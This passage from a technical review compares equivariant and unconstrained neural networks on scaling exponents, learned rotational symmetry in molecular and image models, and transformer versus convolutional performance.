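| Compute exponent $\gamma$ | 0.268 | 0.236 |
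| 95% interval for $\gamma$ | 0.213 to 0.284 | 0.212 to 0.267 |
| Best use of ten times the compute | 2.0 times the weights, 5.1 times the data | 4.8 times the weights, 2.1 times the data |

The equivariant network had about half the error of the standard one at every compute budget. In the fitted curves, the standard network's error is 2.3 times the equivariant network's at $10^{16}$ operations and 1.8 times at $10^{19}$, but the intervals for the two compute exponents overlap, so the experiment does not show that this ratio falls as compute grows.

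In a second series, they kept the budget at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the number of different tokens in the training set from 2 million to 200 billion. The smallest set contained fewer than 400 scenes' worth of tokens, and the networks trained on it for hundreds of thousands of passes. The equivariant network's advantage grew as the data shrank. Data augmentation, with new random transformations on every pass, eliminated this advantage when training lasted for thousands of passes.

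At the other end of the range, where the network saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference because the simulated scenes already came in many orientations. The factor of two remained there, even though built-in symmetry is supposed to matter least when data is plentiful.

### Molecular energies and forces

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the gap between networks with and without built-in symmetry grows with scale. Their networks predicted the energy of a molecule and the force on each of its atoms, which normally requires a computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculation. They trained each network for one pass over 34 million molecules from the Open Molecules 2025 dataset, about 920 million atoms in total.

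All four of their architectures pass messages between nearby atoms and ignore the order in which the atoms are listed:

- The unconstrained network receives the positions of neighbouring atoms relative to one another, so it ignores shifts of the whole molecule but has no rotational symmetry.
- EGNN stores ordinary numbers and arrows at each atom, and the arrows turn with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles, which rotation does not change, but each message can depend on four atoms at once.
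- eSEN stores quantities of higher order. An order-0 quantity is a plain number, an order-1 quantity is an arrow, and an order-$\ell$ quantity has $2\ell+1$ components that capture finer angular detail.

The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted compute exponents.

| Network | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Ten times the compute divides the error by | Compute needed to halve the error |
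|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 1.4 | 132 times |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 1.5 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 1.8 | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 | 2.5 | 5.6 times |

On these curves, the unconstrained network has 2.4 times the error of eSEN at $10^{16}$ operations and 4.4 times at $10^{17}$. The architectures ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh plotted error against hours on identical graphics processors. Within each architecture, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, so the best way to use more computation is to increase the number of weights and the amount of data by similar factors. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same rule for language models in 2022.

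Two checks support the main result. Within a single architecture, eSEN, raising the highest internal order from 2 to 4 increased the compute exponent. A large difference in exponents between the unconstrained network and eSEN also remained when they were compared on 4 million molecules of more varied kinds, including electrolytes, metal complexes and biomolecules.

### Augmentation and symmetry penalties instead of architecture

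Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried other ways to give the unconstrained network the symmetry. In one experiment, they added a symmetry term to the loss, which trained the network to predict the correctly rotated forces for five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This is closer to augmentation than to the symmetry penalty described in the first section, which compares the network's outputs with one another and needs no labels.

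The term slightly raised the data exponent, lowered the size exponent and left the compute exponent at about 0.14. Processing six copies of each molecule takes six times the compute, so with the same compute the network's error was about $6^{0.142} \approx 1.3$ times as high as without the term. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's formula, a smaller size exponent means that the error falls more slowly as $N$ grows, so extra weights help less, though they interpret it as a sign that extra weights help more.

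In another experiment, they trained on 1% of the data, about 340,000 molecules, for 100 passes. Without random rotations as data augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and its error stopped following a power law. With them, its error again followed the curve from the full dataset, with an exponent of about 0.14. Augmentation therefore substituted for fresh data, as it had for Brehmer and colleagues, but it did not make the curve steeper, and eSEN's lead kept growing with further training.

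Finally, they averaged the trained network's predictions over several random rotations of each test molecule. The improvement was small and levelled off at about 32 rotations, and the size exponent did not change.

*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes another form of symmetry training, in which the training objective encourages a transformer's internal representations to transform predictably when the molecule rotates. The paper reports that this transformer improved steadily with size when every size received the same number of training samples, while a transformer trained with augmentation alone got worse as it grew. The runs were short, so the larger augmented networks may have been undertrained.

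Training length matters in other fields too. *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) continued one set of runs far beyond the usual stopping point and found that the error of augmented networks may slowly approach that of equivariant ones. Closing the gap would take an extremely large number of passes through the data, so a comparison that stops after a fixed number of passes favours the equivariant network. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026), unconstrained networks matched the accuracy of the best equivariant ones on large, varied datasets and ran very fast once trained, though they often needed more passes.

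*Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) tested networks that model the effects of eddies too small for a fluid simulation to resolve. Equivariance helped most when both the network and the dataset were small. A convolutional network trained without augmentation nearly caught up with an augmented one once it had the full dataset, as in the single-pass experiments of Brehmer and colleagues. But in practice such a network has to run at every point of the simulation grid, and its training data are hard to produce, so small networks and small datasets are the normal case.

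### Why the gap grows in one study and not in the other

In both studies, the data exponent rises with equivariance, from 0.38 to 0.73 in the collision study and from 0.31 to 0.75 between the unconstrained network and eSEN in the molecular study. The size exponent falls from 0.91 to 0.35 in the collision study but rises from 0.28 to 0.82 in the molecular study. Because the smaller exponent has more influence on $\gamma$, GATr's slow fall in error with size outweighs its gain in data efficiency at large budgets.

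The difference in tasks may explain this. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that GATr does well when small because it can represent free flight under gravity with very few weights. Lowering the error further requires detecting collisions precisely, which takes many ordinary channels of the kind a standard transformer also has. They offer this as only one possible explanation, along with less mature initialisation methods for the equivariant network and differences in width and depth. In molecules, by contrast, energies and forces depend on the angles between atoms throughout, and high-order features represent those angles directly.

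The order of the features is probably the most important difference. GATr's 16-number objects consist of plain numbers (order 0) and arrow-like quantities (order 1). The closest match in the molecular study is EGNN, whose compute exponent of 0.173 is only a little above the unconstrained network's 0.142. Most of the rise to 0.403 occurs among the three networks that respect rotation exactly. GemNet-OC has a higher exponent than EGNN even though its features are of order 0, because its messages involve more atoms. The molecular study is therefore strong evidence that richer geometric features scale better, but weaker evidence that exact symmetry does.

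By the theorem of Tahmasebi and Jegelka, a continuous symmetry can improve the rate only by reducing the number of dimensions. Zhao and Ren calculate the effect for molecules. Ignoring shifts and rotations removes six of a molecule's coordinates. The dataset's molecules average 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, so the size exponent should rise by a factor of $81/75$, about 8%. The unconstrained network already ignored shifts, which leaves 4% for rotation. But the size exponent of eSEN is nearly three times that of the unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that the rotation group, which has only three dimensions, seems too small to explain such a change, and they call for a theory that does.

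The studies also used different baselines. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers of similar design, in which every token can attend to every other. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a standard transformer, but its error stopped improving early in training, so they used a simple message-passing network with five layers as their unconstrained baseline. A transformer with a billion weights has learned this kind of task, as the next section describes. The equivariant networks, EGNN and eSEN, had twelve layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose these depths because, in a test at about a million weights, the unconstrained network got worse with depth while the equivariant ones improved. A stronger unconstrained design might have had a higher exponent, and the study did not test pretraining, which helps such models.

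Counting operations instead of hours can also change the result. Brehmer and colleagues counted nominal operations, which ignore how efficiently a program uses the hardware. In their experiments, two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, and the equivariant network used the processors less efficiently. If the standard transformer could perform ten times as many operations in the same time, its error would fall by a factor of $10^{0.268} \approx 1.9$, which would cancel nearly all of the equivariant network's advantage. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours, so their result avoids this problem.

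How much equivariance slows training varies widely between designs. In *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025), an equivariant network that generates 3D molecular shapes trained about 3.5 times more slowly than an ordinary one with a similar number of weights, and almost 5 times more slowly when the larger versions were compared. In roughly equal computing time on one dataset, the ordinary network made 50 passes through the data and the equivariant one made 10.

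Some of this extra training time comes from immature software. Favaro, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, cut the training time of an equivariant network for particle physics from 166 hours to 57 by rewriting its operations, without changing its accuracy. They also cut a standard transformer's time from 15 hours to 9. A simplified equivariant network took 16 hours, so an equivariant network does not have to be several times slower than a standard one.

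Neither study is large by current standards. Brehmer and colleagues stopped at $10^{19}$ operations, about a millionth of the $10^{25}$ they give for the largest language models of 2024. In the molecular study, each network had to fit on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. The unconstrained network ranged from 0.2 to 79 million weights, but eSEN ranged only from 0.4 to 3.7 million, so eSEN's curve, the steepest, is based on the narrowest range of sizes.

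### Later tests on particle jets and photographs

Favaro and colleagues ran a larger test with a different symmetry, Lorentz symmetry, which covers rotations and changes in the observer's speed. When protons collide in a particle accelerator, they often produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. The networks had to identify the kind of particle that started each jet. The detector and the beam direction break Lorentz symmetry, so the equivariant networks could also learn departures from it.

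The experiments used three simulated datasets of about 100 million jets each and networks of five sizes, from under a million weights to about 40 million. The dataset size was fixed, so the fit covers only scaling with the number of weights. The table compares a standard transformer with L-GATr-slim, the simplified equivariant network.

| Dataset | Size exponent, standard | Size exponent, equivariant | Error floor, standard | Error floor, equivariant |
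|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark jets, momenta only | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.2335 | 0.2196 |
| Ten kinds of jet, with extra particle data | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.4030 | 0.3706 |
| Flavour tagging, with 19 extra features | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.4203 | 0.4198 |

On top-quark jets the exponents overlap and the equivariant network has a lower floor, so it keeps its lead at any size. On the second dataset the standard transformer has a steeper curve but a worse floor, so its higher exponent is not the advantage it would be if the floors were equal.

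Flavour tagging means identifying which type of quark started a jet. The useful inputs are measurements of individual particle tracks, such as how far a track passes from the collision point, and the networks received these as plain numbers that the symmetry does not affect. All the architectures reached nearly the same error on this task. On the first two datasets, the standard transformer was still the best choice when the network had to classify a jet in under about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, but the equivariant network was better when given more time.

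For photographs, the advantage shrinks as data grows. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compared an ordinary convolutional network with a version equivariant to quarter-turns on nine datasets, training both from scratch. The gain in accuracy roughly followed the line

$$\text{gain in percentage points} = 52.74 - 9.72\,\log_{10} n,$$

where $n$ is the number of training images. The line gives about 24 points for 1,000 images, 14 for 10,000 and 4 for 100,000, and reaches zero at about 270,000. The datasets where the symmetry helped most were also those where pretraining helped the ordinary network most, so pretraining can do much of the same work. How far the images in a dataset actually came in all orientations did not predict the gain.

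Extending that line beyond the data would be a mistake. ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, lies far past the zero point, and the line would predict a loss of more than 6 points there. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer with a small symmetry group built in on ImageNet. With half the weights and a fifth less training time, it came within 0.4 points of an ordinary transformer. When widened to the same number of weights and the same training time, it scored 80.4% against 79.5%. This does not contradict the study of nine datasets, which used a different symmetry and architecture, but the trend measured with one design did not predict the result for the other.

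### How far the fitted curves can be trusted

Lippmann and Hamprecht describe experiments in which networks with a built-in symmetry improved faster as data grew, but networks trained with data augmentation were more accurate on small datasets. This result contradicts the usual advice to build in symmetry when data are scarce. They call the evidence conflicting and advise against any general rule.

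In the molecular fits, the part of the error that depends on the amount of data is about $156/D^{0.311}$ for the unconstrained network and $135{,}000/D^{0.753}$ for eSEN. At the full dataset, eSEN's term is about ten times smaller. The two terms are equal at about 4.4 million atoms, or 160,000 molecules, and below that the unconstrained network would have the smaller term. But the smallest dataset in the fit had about 3.4 million molecules, so no measurement confirms this crossing. The constants are also uncertain, and eSEN's could be several times larger or smaller.

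Within the measured range, the fits can rank architectures on the same task and guide a developer in splitting a budget between weights and data. Moderate extrapolation is reasonable if the data, tuning and model family stay the same. Zhao and Ren point out that uncertainty in the exponent makes a forecast worse with every further factor of ten. For eSEN, one fitting method gives an interval of 0.401 to 0.406 for the compute exponent, and the other gives 0.342 to 0.451. At a thousand times the compute, the two ends of the wider interval give predicted errors that differ by a factor of two.

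These intervals come from refitting the formula to random resamples of the same runs, so they also leave out errors from poor tuning or a wrong formula. Brehmer and colleagues found that fewer of their measurements than expected fell inside the 95% bands, and that their formula underestimated the error of the largest equivariant networks. An error floor can also make the exponent look lower than it is. If the true error were $0.2 + C^{-0.4}$, the measured slope would be 0.30 between $C = 1$ and $C = 10$, and only 0.13 between 100 and 1,000. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report that when they fitted the floor freely, it came out near zero for all four architectures, but in the jet experiments the floors clearly differed between networks with and without the symmetry.

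The fits in the collision study can't reliably predict which network would have the lower error at the scale of the largest models. If the central curves are extended, the standard transformer would catch up with the equivariant one at very roughly $10^{27}$ operations, $10^8$ times as many as in the largest run. At $10^{25}$ operations, the equivariant network would still have the lower error, by a factor of about 1.2. But if the exponents are at the ends of their intervals, its error at that scale could be anywhere from 3.8 times lower to 1.5 times higher than the standard transformer's.

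## Tests of whether unconstrained networks learn symmetry from data

An unconstrained network trained on randomly rotated examples can be nearly as accurate as an equivariant one. Accuracy alone does not show that it has learned the symmetry, because a larger or faster network may make smaller errors of other kinds. Researchers therefore test the symmetry of trained networks directly. On inputs like the training data, broken symmetry usually accounts for a small part of the error. The evidence for this is weaker on unfamiliar inputs and for quantities that rotate in complicated ways.

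### Measuring a learned symmetry

A network that predicts forces can be tested for rotational equivariance by rotating the molecule, running the network and rotating the predicted forces back. An equivariant network gives the same result for every rotation, so the spread of the results measures how far the network is from equivariance.

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) expresses this spread as a share of the network's error, splitting the squared error as Arbel and colleagues did for renumbered classes. Suppose one component of the true force is 10, and the network's predictions from two equally likely orientations are 8 and 9 after being rotated back. The mean squared error is 2.5. The variance of the two predictions, which comes from broken symmetry, is 0.25, or 10% of that error.

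Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, compare the quantities themselves instead of their squares. In the same example, the standard deviation of the answers is 0.5 and the typical error is $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$, a ratio of 32%. The same network can therefore look about three times less symmetric in this paper than in one that compares squares.

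Cosine similarity compares the directions of two predictions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0.99 if they are about 8 degrees apart, and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine similarity ignores differences in length and does not measure the asymmetry relative to the network's other errors.

A derivative measures how fast the output changes as a transformation begins. Take $f(x,y) = x^2 + 1.1y^2$, which is nearly but not exactly invariant under rotation. At the point $(1,1)$, turning the input by an angle $\theta$ gives $2.1 + 0.1\sin 2\theta$, so the derivative at $\theta = 0$ is 0.2. At $(1,0)$ the derivative is zero, even though a quarter-turn raises the output from 1 to 1.1. The derivative therefore has to be averaged over many inputs, and it gives little information about large transformations. But the chain rule splits it into one contribution per layer, which shows where a network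 breaks the symmetry.

Hidden layers are harder to test because nobody knows in advance how their features should transform. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) uses the mutual information between a layer's responses to the original and transformed inputs, which measures how much one response reveals about the other. The score is highest when a one-to-one rule links the two responses, as equivariance requires. But such a rule, however irregular, exists for any layer that keeps all the information about its input, so a high score is weak evidence of a simple symmetry.

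### Convolution-like structure in networks for images

Before most of these measurements, researchers tested whether a fully connected network could learn the structure of a convolution. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) began by measuring how much that structure improves accuracy. A network with eight convolutional layers classified 88.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A locally connected version without weight sharing scored 86.1%, and a fully connected version scored 64.8%. Locality therefore added about 21 points, and weight sharing added less than three.

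Ordinary training does not find local connections in a fully connected network. Neyshabur's training rule, β-LASSO, repeatedly shrinks the weights towards zero and removes those that stay small. With this rule, a shallower fully connected network reached 85.2% accuracy, up from 78.6% with ordinary training. The surviving weights clustered in small neighbourhoods, so the network had learned locality, but it had not learned to share weights. The rule does not use information about which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the network's accuracy. The rule also acts on each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry under rotations of pixel space that Li and colleagues' lower bound requires.

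Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained fully connected networks without a specially designed penalty. The networks developed local filters that together covered the whole input when the data had local structure beyond correlations between pairs of positions, such as a sharp edge. This learned structure therefore depends on the statistics of the data, whereas a convolutional network has it built in.

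Large image classifiers show the reverse effect, partly losing a built-in symmetry. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) applied the derivative measure to 410 trained models. More accurate models were more equivariant to small shifts. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and apply attention to them.

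The main cause is aliasing, in which a coarse grid of pixels misrepresents a fine pattern. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between bright and dark, and a layer keeps every second pixel, so that its output is entirely bright. If the image shifts by one pixel, the output becomes entirely dark, although it should only have moved by half a pixel. Non-linearities add to the problem because they create new fine patterns. Convolutional networks and transformers both contain layers that cause aliasing.

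Gruver and colleagues found that filtering out fine patterns before downsampling made one convolutional network more equivariant, but that more data, a larger model or a better training procedure had a greater effect. They also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, which had no built-in rotation symmetry, on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. Its error was 1.14%, lower than the 2.28% of an early rotation-equivariant network but higher than the 0.68% of the best one in their comparison.

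### A plain transformer trained on molecules

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues ran the most direct test on molecules in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, first posted in October 2025 and since revised and retitled. They trained a transformer based on the language model Llama 2 on 4 million molecules from Open Molecules 2025. Its inputs are each atom's type and raw coordinates, along with the molecule's charge and spin. The architecture does not encode which atoms are close together or that rotating a molecule rotates the forces.

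The network first learns to predict rounded values one at a time, as a language model predicts words, and then learns to output the exact energy and the force on each atom. It has no built-in rotational symmetry, but both training stages use random rotations, so the training does include that assumption. In the second stage, the network is permutation-equivariant by design because every atom can attend to every other and there are no position codes.

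After training, attention between atoms fell with distance. In early layers it fell roughly as $1/r^2$, like the electrostatic force between two charges, and in later layers roughly as $1/r$, like their energy. In the early layers it dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the range in which designers of graph networks commonly set cutoffs by hand. It levelled off only beyond about 20 ångströms, probably because the training data contain few pairs of atoms that far apart. In later layers, isolated atoms attended over longer distances than atoms in crowded regions, an adjustment that a fixed cutoff cannot make. Some attention heads followed other patterns, such as attending almost entirely to the nearest atom.

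The resemblance to physical laws is only suggestive. Attention weights are positive and sum to one, while electrostatic forces can attract or repel, so the same rate of decline does not mean that the network calculates the force. Kreiman and colleagues tested the connection on artificial energies that fell as $1/r$, $1/r^2$ or $1/r^4$. The attention exponents were in the correct order and moved closer to the true values with more data and larger models. The correlation ($R^2 = 0.98$) rests on only three exponents, and the network still underestimated the steepest one.

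Kreiman and colleagues tested symmetry directly. Across rotations, the predicted forces had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. To test the effect of atom order, they added position codes, which let the network treat the first atom in the list differently from the second. Shuffling the atoms then changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) on average, which was under 5% of the model's error. They still advise building permutation symmetry in, because in a transformer it only requires leaving out the position codes, which saves work.

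They then compared a billion-weight version to a small version of eSEN, the equivariant network with the steepest curve in the previous section. Both trained on the same molecules with about the same number of operations, and the test molecules had chemical compositions absent from the training data.

| | eSEN, small | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training operations | about $10^{20}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{19}$ |
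| Training speed, atoms per second | 32,000 | 42,000 |
| Time for one prediction on 100 atoms | 26.3 ms | 17.2 ms |
| Energy error | 130 meV | 118 meV |
| Force error | 13.0 meV/Å | 18.4 meV/Å |

Kreiman and colleagues describe the transformer's accuracy as matching eSEN's. Its energy error is 9% lower, but its force error is 41% higher, and simulations of moving atoms depend on the forces. Its speed advantage may also shrink for large molecules, because full attention compares every pair of atoms, while eSEN passes messages only between nearby ones.

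### Training the hidden layers to respect rotation

Random rotations only push the final output towards the symmetry. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* introduces TransIP, a method that also trains the hidden representation of an ordinary transformer. For a molecule $m$ and a random rotation $g$, the transformer $f$ encodes both the molecule and its rotated copy. A small second network $T$ receives the first code and the rotation, and has to predict the second code. Training adds the penalty

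$$\big\|\,f(gm) - T(g, f(m))\,\big\|^2$$

to the errors in energy and force. Nobody has to specify how the code should rotate, because $T$ learns the rule. A transformer that gave every molecule the same code would also bring the penalty to zero, but it could not predict energies or forces.

After five passes through a million molecules, a version of TransIP with 14 million weights had a force error of 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained on random rotations alone. With 4 million molecules, the force errors were 147 and 180, and the energy errors were nearly equal. Between the smallest and largest datasets, the hidden symmetry error fell by 48% and the predictions improved. This does not show that better symmetry caused the better predictions, since more data would improve both.

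To check what the transformer had learned, the researchers rotated 100 different molecules in the same way and looked for a single rotation matrix that would account for the change in all of their codes. One matrix explained most of the change. But the codes have many entries, so a matrix fitted to only 100 molecules has a lot of freedom, and the result is suggestive at best.

Longer training brought TransIP close to small equivariant networks. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer and the networks below were trained on the same molecules and evaluated on the same test set, but their training budgets differed.

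| Network | Rotational symmetry | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| eSEN, medium | Exact | 6.8 |
| eSEN, small, forces computed from the energy | Exact | 11.1 |
| eSEN, small, forces predicted directly | Exact | 13.0 |
| TransIP, 302 million weights | Learned, with the hidden penalty | 14.7 |
| Kreiman and colleagues, 1 billion weights | Learned, with random rotations | 18.4 |

TransIP's largest version processes about 25,000 atoms per second, and the small eSEN about 15,000. For these longer runs, the researchers also gave TransIP the distances between atoms, both as inputs and as adjustments to the attention scores. Distances do not change under rotation, so TransIP did not have to learn all of the symmetry from data.

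### How much of the error comes from broken symmetry

Shen and colleagues tracked the share of error due to broken rotational symmetry as three unconstrained networks trained. EScAIP predicts forces on atoms, Proteína generates protein backbones and VoxMol reconstructs molecules on a three-dimensional grid. In all three, the share dropped to about 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. EScAIP reached that level after about a quarter of one pass through 950,000 molecules.

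They attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Early in training, the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature was smaller for the symmetry part of the loss than for the rest: 1,000 times smaller for EScAIP, about 100 times for Proteína and about 10 times for VoxMol.

EScAIP is the easiest case because rotating the input does not change its hidden features. Only the last layer can break the symmetry, by using different weights for the $x$, $y$ and $z$ components of the force, so learning the symmetry only requires three lists of weights to become equal. The share of its error that came from broken symmetry ended at 0.006%. VoxMol's share rose again to between 5% and 10% by 50,000 steps, as its other errors shrank faster. Proteína's share also rose after an initial drop, and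 after a million steps it ranged from 0.04% on pure noise to about 6% on nearly noise-free structures. When EScAIP trained on only 500 or 5,000 molecules, its symmetry error kept growing late in training.

A network's output can be almost equivariant even if its hidden layers are not. VoxMol's codes for a molecule and its rotated copy had a cosine similarity of 0.64, only slightly higher than the 0.58 between different molecules. Rotating the codes along with the molecule did not make them match either.

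Domina and colleagues found a larger asymmetry in PET, a transformer that passes messages between atoms. The median ratio of symmetry error to total error was 10% for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stress, a measure of the internal forces in a material. In terms of squared error, these ratios are very roughly 1%, 10% and 7%, which are closer to the figures from Shen and colleagues.

The share of error that Shen and colleagues report is, strictly, the share that averaging the trained network's answers over rotations would remove. They present it as an estimate of what an equivariant network would remove, leaving aside differences in speed and ease of training, but a network with the symmetry built in learns a different function from the start. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, averaging the unconstrained network's answers over rotations helped only a little, so most of eSEN's lead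 cannot come from the symmetry of its outputs alone.

### Unfamiliar inputs and demanding targets

Augmentation trains a network to respect a symmetry only on transformed copies of the training data. Gruver and colleagues found that image models were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and even less equivariant on medical images of tissue and retinas. The drop was similar in convolutional networks and transformers, so built-in convolution did not prevent it.

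A network may not learn rotational symmetry if its training data lacks varied orientations. *EquiVLA* (2026) tested GR00T N1.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions, by rotating its inputs in steps of 45 degrees. The model's equivariance error grew steadily up to 180 degrees, probably because robot training scenes are rarely upside down. Adding equivariance to the model reduced the average error by a factor of 27.

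Some quantities are also harder to learn than energies and forces. Domina and colleagues trained PET on an order-8 target derived from the density of electrons around each atom. Such a target has 17 components that mix under rotation. PET's only geometric inputs are distances and vectors, and after 2,000 passes through the data it had learned nothing and predicted values close to zero. Its symmetry error still fell, because zero stays zero under any rotation. A low symmetry error is therefore meaningful only alongside a low prediction error. The network learned the target when given geometric inputs up to order 4 or 8, but order 2 was not enough.

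They also trained PET on a quantity that changes sign when a molecule is mirrored. The error stayed flat for about 120 passes through the data, then fell sharply once the hidden layers began to represent handedness. In a separate network that labels particle tracks, most labels stayed the same under rotation, but some points changed class, mainly in small structures that the network already classified unreliably. These failures would be hard to see in an average over all points.

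Small errors in predicted forces matter more when a simulation repeats them. A molecular simulation uses the predicted forces to move each atom a tiny distance, then predicts the forces again. Kreiman and colleagues simulated five molecules for 100 picoseconds (100 trillionths of a second), or 200,000 steps. The total energy should have stayed constant, but it drifted significantly when the network predicted forces directly. The drift stopped after they fine-tuned the network to calculate forces from the slope of its predicted energy, although this made training less stable.

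The drift came from forces that did not correspond to any energy. Broken rotational symmetry is a separate fault and needs a different fix. If a predicted energy depends on a molecule's orientation, calculating forces from it produces a false twist that can set an isolated molecule spinning, even while the total energy stays constant. At room temperature, a false energy difference of 10 meV between two orientations would make the favoured one about 1.5 times as likely. In practice the effect can be small. Domina and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Langer and colleagues in which PET, trained with random rotations, gave stable simulations of liquids and solids.

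Averaging a trained network's predictions over rotations can reduce the remaining asymmetry, but it requires extra runs for every prediction. Domina and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, recalculating only the last layer's weights with a penalty on asymmetry. For most of PET's outputs the gain was modest, because random rotations during training had already removed most of the asymmetry. For stress, which the network had learned late, the method halved the symmetry error and raised the prediction error by less than 1%.

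## What the strongest vision and molecular models have kept and dropped

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time. The designers of leading image and molecular models were instead trying to get the best results, so their choices are observational evidence about which built-in structure is worth having. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in data, computing budget and training method as well as architecture. If it does well without a particular symmetry built in, the symmetry was not necessary for that result, but removing it may not have helped.

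### The Vision Transformer and the size of the dataset

Convolutional networks led image recognition for most of the 2010s. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced the convolutions with an almost unmodified transformer. Its Vision Transformer cuts a photograph of $224 \times 224$ pixels into 196 patches of $16 \times 16$ pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch contains 768 numbers, which a linear layer turns into a vector. The network adds a learned position code to each vector and then treats the 196 vectors like the words of a sentence, so any patch can attend to any other.

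Cutting the image into patches is a strong assumption. In the smallest of the three main versions, the patch layer maps 768 numbers to 768 numbers with 589,824 weights and applies the same weights to every patch. An unconstrained layer mapping the whole image's 150,528 numbers to 150,528 outputs would need about 22.7 billion weights. Locality reduces the number of weights by a factor of 196, and weight sharing reduces it by another factor of 196. Each later layer also applies the same multilayer perceptron to every patch. The position codes, however, start with no information about which patches are neighbours.

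Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the network on three collections of labelled photographs: ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million) and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 303 million. When trained on ImageNet alone, the transformers scored a few percentage points below similarly sized ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, and the larger transformers did worse than the smaller ones. With more data the order reversed, and only JFT-300M was large enough for the biggest transformers to show their full advantage.

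They then trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. They used no extra regularisation on the small subsets, and with careful tuning the transformer might have caught up with less data.

The best transformer scored 88.55% on ImageNet after 2,500 days of computing on one core of a TPU, Google's AI chip. The best ResNet scored 87.54% after 9,900 days, but the two runs also differed in their training settings. In a separate, fairer comparison on the same dataset, transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy.

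The trained transformer had learned some of the structure that is built into a convolution. Its position codes were similar for neighbouring patches and for patches in the same row or column. In the early layers, some attention heads attended to most of the image and others only to a small area. Heads of the second kind were less common in hybrid networks that ran a ResNet first, which suggests that these local heads played the same role as early convolutions. The hybrids outperformed pure transformers only when compute was limited.

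### Convolutional networks at equal compute

The 2020 result compared a new transformer with a convolutional design from 2015, and later convolutional networks did much better. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which matched or beat Swin Transformers of similar size after both had trained on the larger ImageNet collection. Swin is a transformer that limits attention to local windows, so both designs have strong locality. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution and attention and scored 90.88% on ImageNet after training on about 3 billion images, slightly above the 90.45% of the best pure transformer at the time.

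Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, ran the largest test of a purely convolutional network. They took an existing design, NFNet, and trained it on about 4 billion labelled images without changing the architecture. The error on held-out images followed a power law in compute, as it does for language models. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and compared the results with published transformers:

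| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Training time, TPU-v4 core-hours | Training time, TPU-v3 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | about 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | about 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | about 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | about 280,000 | over 500,000 |

On the newer chip, the convolutional network takes the least time of the four. On the older chip, it takes longer than two of the three transformers, because its designers optimised it for the newer one. The difference between the first three networks is therefore no larger than the effect of changing the chip.

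Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network, and that there is no strong evidence that transformers do better at equal compute. Their comparison supports this for ImageNet classification, where all of these networks are close to the maximum accuracy. It is less controlled than it looks, because the transformers were pretrained on an earlier version of the dataset, with about 3 billion images, and several of the training times are estimates. NFNets had reached only 86.8% on ImageNet without extra data, so convolutional networks also gain a great deal from pretraining.

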